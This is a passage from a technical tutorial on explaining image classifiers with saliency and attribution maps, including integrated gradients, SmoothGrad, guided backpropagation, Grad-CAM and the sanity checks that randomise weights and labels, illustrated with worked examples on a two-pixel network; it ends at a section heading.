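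Greedy search can miss pieces that matter only in combination. Suppose pieces P and Q score 3 together but 0 separately, while R scores 1 alone. The search reveals R first, and adding either P or Q leaves the score at 1. To avoid this, Gu and colleagues' method TRACE tests random sets of a fixed number of pieces. It keeps the highest-scoring sets, makes their pieces more likely in the next round, and repeats. The best set can serve as the explanation or as the starting point for a greedy ranking.

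For ResNet-101 the benefit was small. On images from their "Correct" set, starting with TRACE raised the average response as pieces appeared from 0.841 to 0.848 and reduced the number of passes to about 3,730. But when they removed pieces in the same order, the average response was 0.142 instead of 0.130, so the new ranking was slightly worse at identifying pieces the network needed. The search also optimises nearly the same quantity that the test of adding pieces measures, which favours it over methods that do not.

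TRACE requires the researcher to choose the number of pieces in advance, and its random sampling makes results vary slightly between runs. It still needs a baseline image to fill the hidden pieces. A more thorough search finds the best set of pieces for that baseline, but another baseline may give a different set.

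## Saliency maps: which pixels the score is sensitive to

A saliency map uses the input gradient to show how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Unlike an occlusion map, it does not depend on what the program puts in place of covered pixels. It also takes less computation, because one forward and one backward pass cover every pixel, while the sliding patch in the earlier example needed 626 forward passes. However, the response to a tiny change may not show which pixels matter most, although people often read the map as such a ranking.

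### From a weighted sum to a map

For a linear classifier, finding the important pixels is easy. If the score is S(x) = w · x + b, the size of each weight in w shows how much the score depends on that pixel. A convolutional network's score is not linear, so Simonyan and colleagues approximate it near a particular image x₀ with a first-order Taylor expansion:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w · (x − x₀), where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀.

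The vector w is the input gradient, and it now serves as the weights. For image A = (0.9, 0.8), both hidden neurons of the two-pixel network are active. Brightening the left pixel raises both h1 and h2, so its derivative is 3 + 1 = 4. Brightening the right pixel raises h1 but lowers h2, so its derivative is 3 − 1 = 2. If the left pixel becomes 0.01 brighter, the expansion predicts that the score will rise by 0.04. This prediction is exact because the change is too small to switch a hidden neuron on or off.

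To draw the map, a program takes the absolute value of each derivative. A pixel in a colour image has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value, so derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 give a saliency of 0.5. They credit Baehrens and colleagues, who had applied a similar technique in Bayesian classification in 2010.

Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that it made clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. They suggest that this is because the sign often depends on the surroundings. For example, the derivatives are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, though both are evidence of a ball. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because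 a few pixels with very large derivatives can otherwise make the rest of the map almost black.

### Using the maps to find objects

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps could locate objects, although their network had learned only from image labels. They entered the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet competition, which required a box around the object. Their procedure had four steps:

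1. Compute the saliency map for a predicted class.
2. Estimate the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency, and the background's colours from the 30% with the lowest.
3. Use these colours in GraphCut, a standard segmentation program, to divide the image into object and background.
4. Draw a box around the largest connected piece of the object.

They repeated this for the five most probable classes. The top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% on the same dataset for Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the previous year. Both of those methods had used location labels in training.

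The result shows that high saliency tends to fall on the object. It is weaker evidence that the maps locate objects precisely, because much of the localization came from the segmentation program. Simonyan and colleagues added that program because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head. The result also doesn't establish that the network relies on the marked pixels, since if a network used the background, a map that correctly showed this would do badly on the test.

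### Sensitivity and contribution

A pixel's sensitivity is how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Its contribution is how much of the score is due to the pixel's present value, compared with some alternative such as black. For image A, which has a score of 2.2, three methods give different numbers:

| Method | Left pixel | Right pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 2 | 6 |
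| Occlusion with black | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Integrated gradients from black | 2.01 | 0.19 | 2.2 |

The input gradient is a slope, so its entries need not add up to the score. The occlusion drops, as shown earlier, count h1's contribution twice. Integrated gradients, explained below, divides the full score between the pixels. All three methods rank the left pixel first, but they differ greatly on the right one. The right pixel's gradient is half the left pixel's, but integrated gradients assigns it less than a tenth of the score.

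The difference is greatest where the gradient is zero. For the image (0.2, 0.5), the sums inside both hidden neurons are −0.3, so the score and both derivatives are zero and the saliency map is blank. This is correct for tiny changes, but raising the left pixel from 0.2 to 0.9 switches on both neurons and increases the score to 3 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6, which the map doesn't show.

A gradient can also vanish when a feature is already strong, an effect called saturation. Suppose a score depends on one pixel through S(x) = min(2x, 1), which rises until the pixel reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. At x = 0.9 the derivative is zero, although turning the pixel black would lower the score from 1 to 0. Similarly, when a network already detects a wheel with high confidence, small changes to the wheel may have little effect on the score.

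### Integrated gradients

One way around saturation is to collect gradients at many points between the image and a baseline, a reference image that stands for the absence of information. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). For image x and baseline x′, the attribution of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ [∂S/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes in a straight line from the baseline to x. The integral averages the score's derivative with respect to the pixel along this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel's value.

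If the baseline is black, image A brightens from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.8). The left pixel is brighter along the whole path, so h2 is always active. Neuron h1 becomes active when 1.7α exceeds 1, at about α = 0.59. The gradient is therefore (1, −1) for the first 59% of the path and (4, 2) for the other 41%, and its average is (2.235, 0.235). Multiplying by 0.9 and 0.8 gives 2.01 for the left pixel and 0.19 for the right. The right pixel's value is small because it contributes 0.99 through h1 but −0.8 through h2.

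The attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and comparing the attributions' total with S(x) − S(x′) provides a check on the approximation. With the midpoints of 20 equal steps, the attributions for image A are 1.98 and 0.16, which add up to 2.14 instead of 2.2. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5% of the integral.

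They argued for the method from axioms, which are conditions that any good attribution should meet. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) summarises one axiom as follows: if an input and a baseline differ in a single feature but produce different predictions, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the saturation example, where the pixel's derivative is zero. A second axiom requires that two networks that always give identical outputs get identical attributions, even if their internal calculations differ.

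The survey repeats the claim that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a set of desirable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later researchers found counterexamples to the original argument. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. One set combines completeness with three other conditions, including that a feature that doesn't affect the function's output gets zero attribution. These theorems help a researcher who already wants those properties, but they can't show whether an attribution that has them answers the researcher's question.

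The axioms also leave the choice of baseline open. For image A, the choice changes even the signs:

| Baseline | Left pixel | Right pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 2.01 | 0.19 | 2.2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| White (1, 1) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

With a white baseline, the image scores 0.8 less than the baseline, and the attributions split that difference equally between the two pixels. Black is a common baseline for photographs, but any pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, a method that multiplies gradients by pixel values can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network identifies the ball perfectly. The multiplication can also make a map look sharper by adding edges from the photograph that aren't in the gradients.

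*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other baselines, including the average image, a blurred copy of the photograph, and a set of training images over which the program averages the attributions. Researchers have also replaced the straight path, for instance with one that gradually sharpens a blurred image. All these variants keep completeness, so we can't determine which is best by adding up the attributions. Like the fill in an occlusion map, the baseline defines what it means for a pixel to be absent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also acknowledges that the method does not describe interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

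### Why raw maps look noisy

Saliency maps of real photographs often contain scattered bright pixels with no obvious connection to the object. The network may really be sensitive to those pixels at that exact image, but an invisible change to the image can change the pattern completely, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. In the two-pixel network, the almost identical images (0.85, 0.84) and (0.84, 0.85) score 2.08 and 2.07, but their gradients are (4, 2) and (3, 3) because h2 is active only for the first image. In a deep network, hundreds of thousands of neurons can cause such jumps.

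In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the jumps accumulate with depth. They built untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

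Their explanation treats a gradient as a sum over all paths from input to output, counting only the paths on which every neuron is active. They assume that each input activates half the neurons in a layer, and that a quarter of the neurons are active for both of any two inputs. A neuron that is active for one input then has a 50% chance of being active for the other. Over L layers, only 1/2^L of the first input's active paths remain active for the second, and the correlation between the two gradients falls to the same value, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

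The correlation declines much more slowly in residual networks, which add each block's input to its output. With batch normalisation, it falls roughly as 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that it is typically 0.7 in a 100-layer residual network if each block's output is scaled down to a tenth before the input is added, and 0.1 without the scaling. By this account, the architecture alone can make one network's maps noisier than another's.

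The theory describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen as training proceeds. The formula also applies to two ordinary, different inputs. Two nearly identical photographs share far more active neurons, so their gradients should be more alike than the formula predicts. Smilkov and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a trained network. They gradually changed a photograph into a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice. The derivatives for one pixel fluctuated sharply along the way, although the network classified every image correctly. They show this for only one example, but it is what we would expect if much of the noise in the maps comes from local jumps.

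### SmoothGrad

If the gradient fluctuates around an image, an average over nearby images may be more informative than the value at one point. The method Smilkov and colleagues propose, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient for each copy, and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇S(x + ε_k),

where each ε_k is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise level is σ as a share of the range of pixel values. At a noise level of 10%, h1 is active for almost every noisy copy of image A and h2 for 76% of them, so with enough copies the average gradient is about (3.76, 2.24) instead of (4, 2). Averaging can also fill in a blank map. At (0.2, 0.5) with 20% noise, each hidden neuron is active in about 14% of the copies, and the result is about (0.58, 0.29) instead of zero.

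For the convolutional network Inception v3, Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with 10% to 20% noise, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, especially for objects on uniform backgrounds. Guided backpropagation, which a later section covers, sometimes produced sharper maps but tended to fail on such backgrounds. Adding noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps.

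Smilkov and colleagues judged all of this by eye because they had no correct maps to compare against. One of their criteria was that the highlights should fall on the object rather than the background, which assumes that the network uses the object. They also acknowledged that SmoothGrad may sharpen the maps for other reasons, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. In the example with 10% noise, the left pixel of image A exceeds 1 in 16% of the copies, and the gradients for those copies describe the network's response to images that cannot exist. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting error inherent noise and measures it as the probability of leaving the range, which it reports to be as high as 12.62%. Using more copies doesn't help, because the same share will be out of range.

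### Changing the gradient without changing a prediction

The methods so far try to make better use of the gradient of a class score, but this gradient may have little to do with the network's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image but changes each score's gradient by the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, the saliency map can be almost anything.

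Suppose the two-pixel network has a second class whose score is always 1.2. For image A the scores are 2.2 and 1.2, so the first class has a probability of 0.73, and its saliency map is (4, 2). Now add g(x) = −4x1 + 5x2 to both scores. They become 2.6 and 1.6, but the difference between them is the same, so the probability is still 0.73. The network's predictions for every other image are also unchanged. But the gradient of the first score is now (0, 7), so the left pixel, which was the more important one in the first map, has no importance in the new one.

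Taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores avoids this problem because g cancels. In the example, the result is (4, 2) before and after the change. The gradient of a class's log probability is also unaffected. However, Srinivas and Fleuret show that these gradients can be unstable too. Adding a small, rapid ripple to the training loss barely changes its value but can change its slope a lot. For example, a ripple of height 0.001 that oscillates 10,000 times as fast as an ordinary sine wave has slopes of up to 10.

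Occlusion has the same weakness if it tracks a class score, because the drop in the score includes the drop in g. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy in tests that delete pixels. But Simonyan and colleagues preferred class scores for synthesising images, for the reason given earlier.

The argument shows that a network's predictions don't require its maps to highlight objects, but the maps of ordinarily trained networks tend to do so. Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to know why. They point out that exp(S_c(x)) can serve as an unnormalised probability density for images of class c. The input gradient then shows how to change an image to make it more typical of the class. They hypothesise that the maps look sensible when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

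To test it, they trained four versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had extra training to bring the implicit density closer to the real distribution, another had training to push it further away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then synthesised images that raised each version's class scores and checked how often a separate network recognised the intended class.

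| Training | Accuracy on real images | Synthesised images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Density pushed further from real images | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Density brought closer to real images | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The maps followed the same pattern. When Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the least salient pixels with the average colour, accuracy held up best for the last two versions in the table and worst for the second. Those two versions might simply tolerate missing pixels better, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used each version's maps to choose which pixels to replace in images given to the standard network. The standard network lost less accuracy with maps from the last two versions than with its own.

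A map from a different network was the better guide, presumably because it showed more clearly where the object was. This is surprising if you treat a saliency map as a record of one network's reasoning. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using class-score gradients to interpret a network. If there is no alternative, they suggest using networks trained like the last two versions and accepting that the maps may still not describe how the network tells classes apart.

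### Do large gradients mark the useful pixels?

Many uses of saliency maps assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption with a measure called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make a copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
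3. Train a new network on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

Training new networks avoids testing the original one on masked images unlike any it has seen. If the assumption holds, the difference should be positive. A random ranking would give an average difference of zero.

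For standard residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. For simpler, fully connected networks, the difference was positive on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing it was often no better than for a random ranking.

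DiffROAR measures how useful the pixels are to a newly trained network, which may not use the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues therefore also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other always contains the same kind of square pattern, which carries no information about the class. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. But the saliency maps of standard networks highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

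Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps were marking places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the maps highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task, for a network with one very wide hidden layer. There, the signal appears in one of several positions, and the gradient is equally large at all of them, including the empty ones, but zero at positions that never contain the signal.

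In an even simpler case, an image has five positions, one containing +1 or −1 and the rest containing 0, and the sign gives the class. A network can classify every image by adding up the five values. The gradient is then 1 at every position, which is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since a signal at any position would change the sum. It is wrong only as a measure of contribution, because the four zeros add nothing to the score. Feature leakage may thus be partly a mistake in how people read the map. Still, people usually want to know which pixels in a photograph led to the label, and the gradient doesn't reliably show this.

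Adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them, gave much more legible maps. Their gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern. In the DiffROAR test, adversarially trained fully connected networks had positive scores at every level below 100%, and adversarially trained residual networks satisfied the assumption reasonably well. Stronger adversarial training gave higher scores. But these are different networks, so we can't infer from their clearer maps what a standard network has learned.

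### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients is less reliable than the plain gradient for some questions, even though it handles saturation and its attributions sum to the change in score from the baseline. Their main theorem covers every method that has this summing property, called completeness, and is also linear. A method is linear if, when a score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel gets the attribution that its own function would give it. The theorem also covers SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features.

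Suppose an image has one pixel, with value x = 0.5, and the baseline is black. The scores f(x) = x and g(x) = min(4x, 1 − x) are both 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the image, so by completeness the pixel's attribution is 0.5 for both. But brightening the pixel slightly raises f and lowers g. The gradients, 1 and −1, show this difference, which can't be recovered from the attribution. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels.

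The theorem states this in terms of a test that uses an attribution to decide between two possible behaviours near an image, such as whether a brighter pixel raises the score or lowers it. The test's specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Each is measured on the network where the test does worst. For complete and linear methods,

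specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which a coin toss also achieves. The proof builds two networks that behave differently near the image but get the same attribution, by adjusting their behaviour further away. It requires only that the type of network can represent simple piecewise linear functions. The plain gradient escapes the theorem because it is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether a score responds to a sufficiently small change.

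To see how often the problem occurs outside the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a family of simple one-variable functions with random coefficients. They found that the sign of a complete and linear attribution was wrong for between 25% and 50% of these functions. They then trained convolutional networks on three datasets of small images, varied the brightness of a sample of pixels by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the effect on the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting whether a brighter pixel would raise the output and whether the output was unusually responsive to that pixel.

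The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data with about ten features. So the experiments don't support going back to plain gradients for photographs. The experiments also test a demanding use of the maps, since changing a single pixel has very little effect on most image classifiers. People usually look at whole highlighted regions, and a method could fail this test and still pick out the right part of a photograph.

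*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, in which attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that assign importance to groups of features, which offers a partial way forward. Group attribution suits the two-pixel network, where h1 depends on both pixels together and any division of its contribution between them is partly a convention.

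Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the network on enough altered images to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's response to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply. Recent search methods apply a similar idea to whole regions. Gu and colleagues report that these methods lead the current tests in which a program adds or removes regions in order of importance, though, as noted earlier, those tests favour the search methods. They describe gradient maps as efficient but say they do not directly measure how regions affect the output.

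Sarpong and Commey treat the impossibility theorem as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem, by Bilodeau and colleagues, is narrower: it concerns complete and linear methods and particular questions about nearby images. Sarpong and Commey also make a practical request that doesn't depend on the broader claim. They ask researchers to report the baseline, the path and any other assumptions along with a heatmap, because two maps that differ in these respects may measure different things. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

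## Methods that mix activations and gradients

Even the plain saliency map uses some activations, because the backward pass depends on which ReLUs were active and which position held the maximum in each pooling window. Several popular methods mix activations and gradients more thoroughly. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation change how the backward pass treats a ReLU, while Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by the activations of an inner layer. These methods usually produce much cleaner pictures than a plain saliency map, but researchers disagree about how much the pictures show about the network.

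### The deconvnet

Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to find the pattern in an image that produced a particular activation. The projections that revealed the grass-detecting channel came from this method, which works as follows:

1. Run the image forward. At each max-pooling step, record the position of the maximum in every window. These records are called switches.
2. Keep the activation of interest and set all others in its layer to zero.
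3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to spread each value over the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the signal reaches the pixels.

For example, if a pooling window holds the activations 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the value passed back from the layer above is 0.5, unpooling gives 0, 0.5 and 0.

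The switches come from one image, so the projection looks like a small piece of that image. The occlusion tests described earlier support some of the projections, because the channel's activation fell when the grey square covered the region shown. Zeiler and Fergus also followed the projections during training and found that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, but the upper layers needed 40 to 50.

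The deconvnet does not look like a gradient method, but Simonyan and colleagues showed that it almost is one. They compared it with backpropagation one operation at a time. At a convolution, backpropagation also applies the flipped filter. At a max-pooling step, it also sends everything to the position of the maximum. The two procedures differ only at the ReLU, where backpropagation checks whether the sum was positive on the way up and the deconvnet checks whether the signal is positive on the way down. (The deconvnet starts from the activation's value and backpropagation starts from 1, but this only rescales the picture.)

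### Three rules for a ReLU

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network without max-pooling, and so without switches. The deconvnet still produced clear patterns for the first three layers, but nothing recognisable for the higher ones. They suggest that a neuron in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so a reconstruction needs information from a particular photograph. Their solution, guided backpropagation, passes a signal back through a ReLU only where both the ReLU's original input and the signal are positive.

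Let z be the sum inside a ReLU and R the signal arriving from the layer above. The table gives the three rules and the pixel values they produce in the two-pixel network, first for the usual score and then for an altered score in which h2 counts against the class.

| Method | Passes R when | 3 h1 + h2 at image B | 3 h1 − h2 at image A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | z > 0 | (3, 3) | (2, 4) |
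| Deconvnet | R > 0 | (4, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

For image B, the signals reaching h1 and h2 are 3 and 1, but h2 is inactive, so backpropagation blocks the 1 and leaves a derivative of 3 for each pixel. The deconvnet lets the 1 through, which adds 1 to the result for the left pixel and subtracts 1 from the result for the right, although a tiny change to either pixel would not affect h2.

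With the altered score at image A, both neurons are active and the signals are 3 and −1. The correct derivatives are 2 for the left pixel and 4 for the right, because h2 lowers the class score and brightening the right pixel reduces h2. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both discard the −1, so they show the two pixels as equally important.

Springenberg and colleagues discard negative signals because these come from neurons that reduce the activation they want to visualise. They call the result an "imputed" version of the gradient. Discarding these signals is a serious omission for a classifier, because evidence against a class helps determine the answer. It can also make different classes look alike. If two classes have scores 3 h1 + h2 and 3 h1 − h2, their true gradients at image A are (4, 2) and (2, 4). Guided backpropagation gives (4, 2) and (3, 3), which are only half as far apart.

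To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their trained network to obtain switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without the switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding the pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation still produced cleaner pictures. They compared the methods only by how the pictures looked.

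### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops the backward pass at an inner layer, usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose this layer because its channels respond to complex features such as object parts and still preserve their locations, which the fully connected layers lose.

Let A^k_ij be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and let Z be the number of positions. The method first averages the gradient of the class score over each channel:

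α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S_c / ∂A^k_ij.

It then uses these averages as weights to add up the activation maps:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. Channel 1 has activations (2, 0) and gradients (0.6, 0.2), so its weight is 0.4. Channel 2 has activations (1, 3) and gradients (−0.1, −0.3), so its weight is −0.2. The weighted sum is 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 at the first position and 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6 at the second. The ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so the map is (0.6, 0). Selvaraju and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object and were worse at locating it.

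Averaging the gradients loses information. A channel with gradients of 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right gets a weight of zero and disappears from the map, however active it is.

The map is also coarse. In VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 positions, so neighbouring values are 16 pixels apart in a 224-pixel image. A program enlarges the map smoothly to fit the photograph. The enlarged map may highlight a cat's head without showing whether the ears or the eyes mattered.

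Grad-CAM extends an earlier method called CAM, which requires a network that averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions and computes the class scores directly from those averages. In such a network, Grad-CAM's values before the ReLU divide the class score, apart from the bias, exactly among the positions. In a network with fully connected layers, this division is only approximate, but Grad-CAM can be used without changing the network. The version of VGG-16 rebuilt for CAM gave the wrong top label for 33.40% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 30.38% for the original.

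Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a bias in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The network was only 82% accurate on a more balanced test set, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training pictures came from an image search, and 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses without changing the number of images, accuracy rose to 90%. This supports their reading of the maps, although counting the men and women in the training pictures would have revealed the same imbalance.

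They also compared the maps with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network. However, both correlations are low, and Grad-CAM may score higher simply because its maps are coarse, like occlusion maps.

For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. This combination, Guided Grad-CAM, showed the location of a "tiger cat" and also its stripes, which they suggest are important for predicting that class. This conclusion depends on whether guided backpropagation would have drawn the stripes even if they didn't affect the prediction.

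### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that for a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for both classes. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that this happens because guided backpropagation and the deconvnet largely reconstruct the input image, whatever the class.

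The analysis starts with an untrained network that has random weights and consists of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. If an image patch has pixel values (1, 0) and the four filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two filters have a positive dot product with the patch. Those two filters add up to (2, 0), which is proportional to the patch. In general, the filters active on a patch all point partly in its direction, and their other components tend to cancel.

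Guided backpropagation adds up only the active filters, with positive weights. If there are enough filters, their weighted sum approximates the image patch, and the overlapping patches together approximate the image. The plain gradient gives the active filters both positive and negative weights, so the patch cancels out and only noise remains. The deconvnet uses positive weights but includes the inactive filters, which also produces noise. With max-pooling, the deconvnet also recovers the image, with some texture-like artefacts. The maximum in a window usually comes from an active neuron, so the switches exclude most of the inactive filters.

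The number of filters needed depends on their size. For filters with 27 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected neuron has a weight for every pixel, so a fully connected network would need far more neurons to achieve the same effect. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons produced a worse picture of a small image than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

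In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of a photograph of a cat, but in a trained one it left out much of the background. Nie and colleagues explain that trained filters respond only to certain patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns disappear. To find out which layers were responsible, they loaded the trained weights into the convolutional layers and left the fully connected layers random. The resulting image was almost the same as for the fully trained network. Guided backpropagation therefore gives some information about what the convolutional layers respond to, but very little about how the fully connected layers use it to choose a class.

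They also used 10,000 ImageNet images to measure how much the maps changed between two randomly chosen classes. The maps changed much more with the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, in both random and trained networks.

Another test by Nie and colleagues is less convincing. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The plain saliency map changed greatly, while the other two maps barely changed. They conclude that only the plain map reflects the network's decision. But Smilkov and colleagues found that plain gradients can fluctuate sharply under invisible noise even when the label stays the same, so the change in the map may have little to do with the new label.

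Selvaraju and colleagues had treated stability in a similar test as a strength. VGG-16 labelled an altered photograph of a cat and a dog "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999, but Grad-CAM still located both animals. Because the researchers had requested maps for the cat and dog classes, this result doesn't show what led the network to predict "airliner".

### Randomising the weights and the labels

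If a map shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea.

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, starting at the output and moving down until no trained weights remain. This took 17 stages for Inception v3. The test compares the map at each stage with the original map. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the trained weights in the other layers unchanged.

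The label test compares the maps of two networks, one trained on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels. The training images were small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The second network was trained until it reached more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. It has to memorise them to do this, so it does no better than chance on new images.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
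|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit is still highlighted |
| Integrated gradients | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Outline remains, signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM also stayed almost the same when the weights were random, as we would expect if its fine detail comes from the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues also applied guided backpropagation to a hand X-ray, using one network trained to estimate the patient's age and another with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have used them to tell which network had been trained.

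Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. They show why even a plain gradient can resemble that output. In a network that applies a single filter and adds up the results, a pixel's derivative depends only on which nearby neurons are active. The pattern of active neurons is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the edge stands out whatever the filter's weights are.

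Integrated gradients keeps the outline because it multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between image and baseline. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background remains visible whatever the weights are. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by leaving out the multiplication. This reduced the similarity between the original map and the map after randomisation to almost half. For a text classifier, the maps changed a lot with or without the multiplication. They recommend comparing maps with and without it to see how much structure comes from the input.

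### Disputes over the tests

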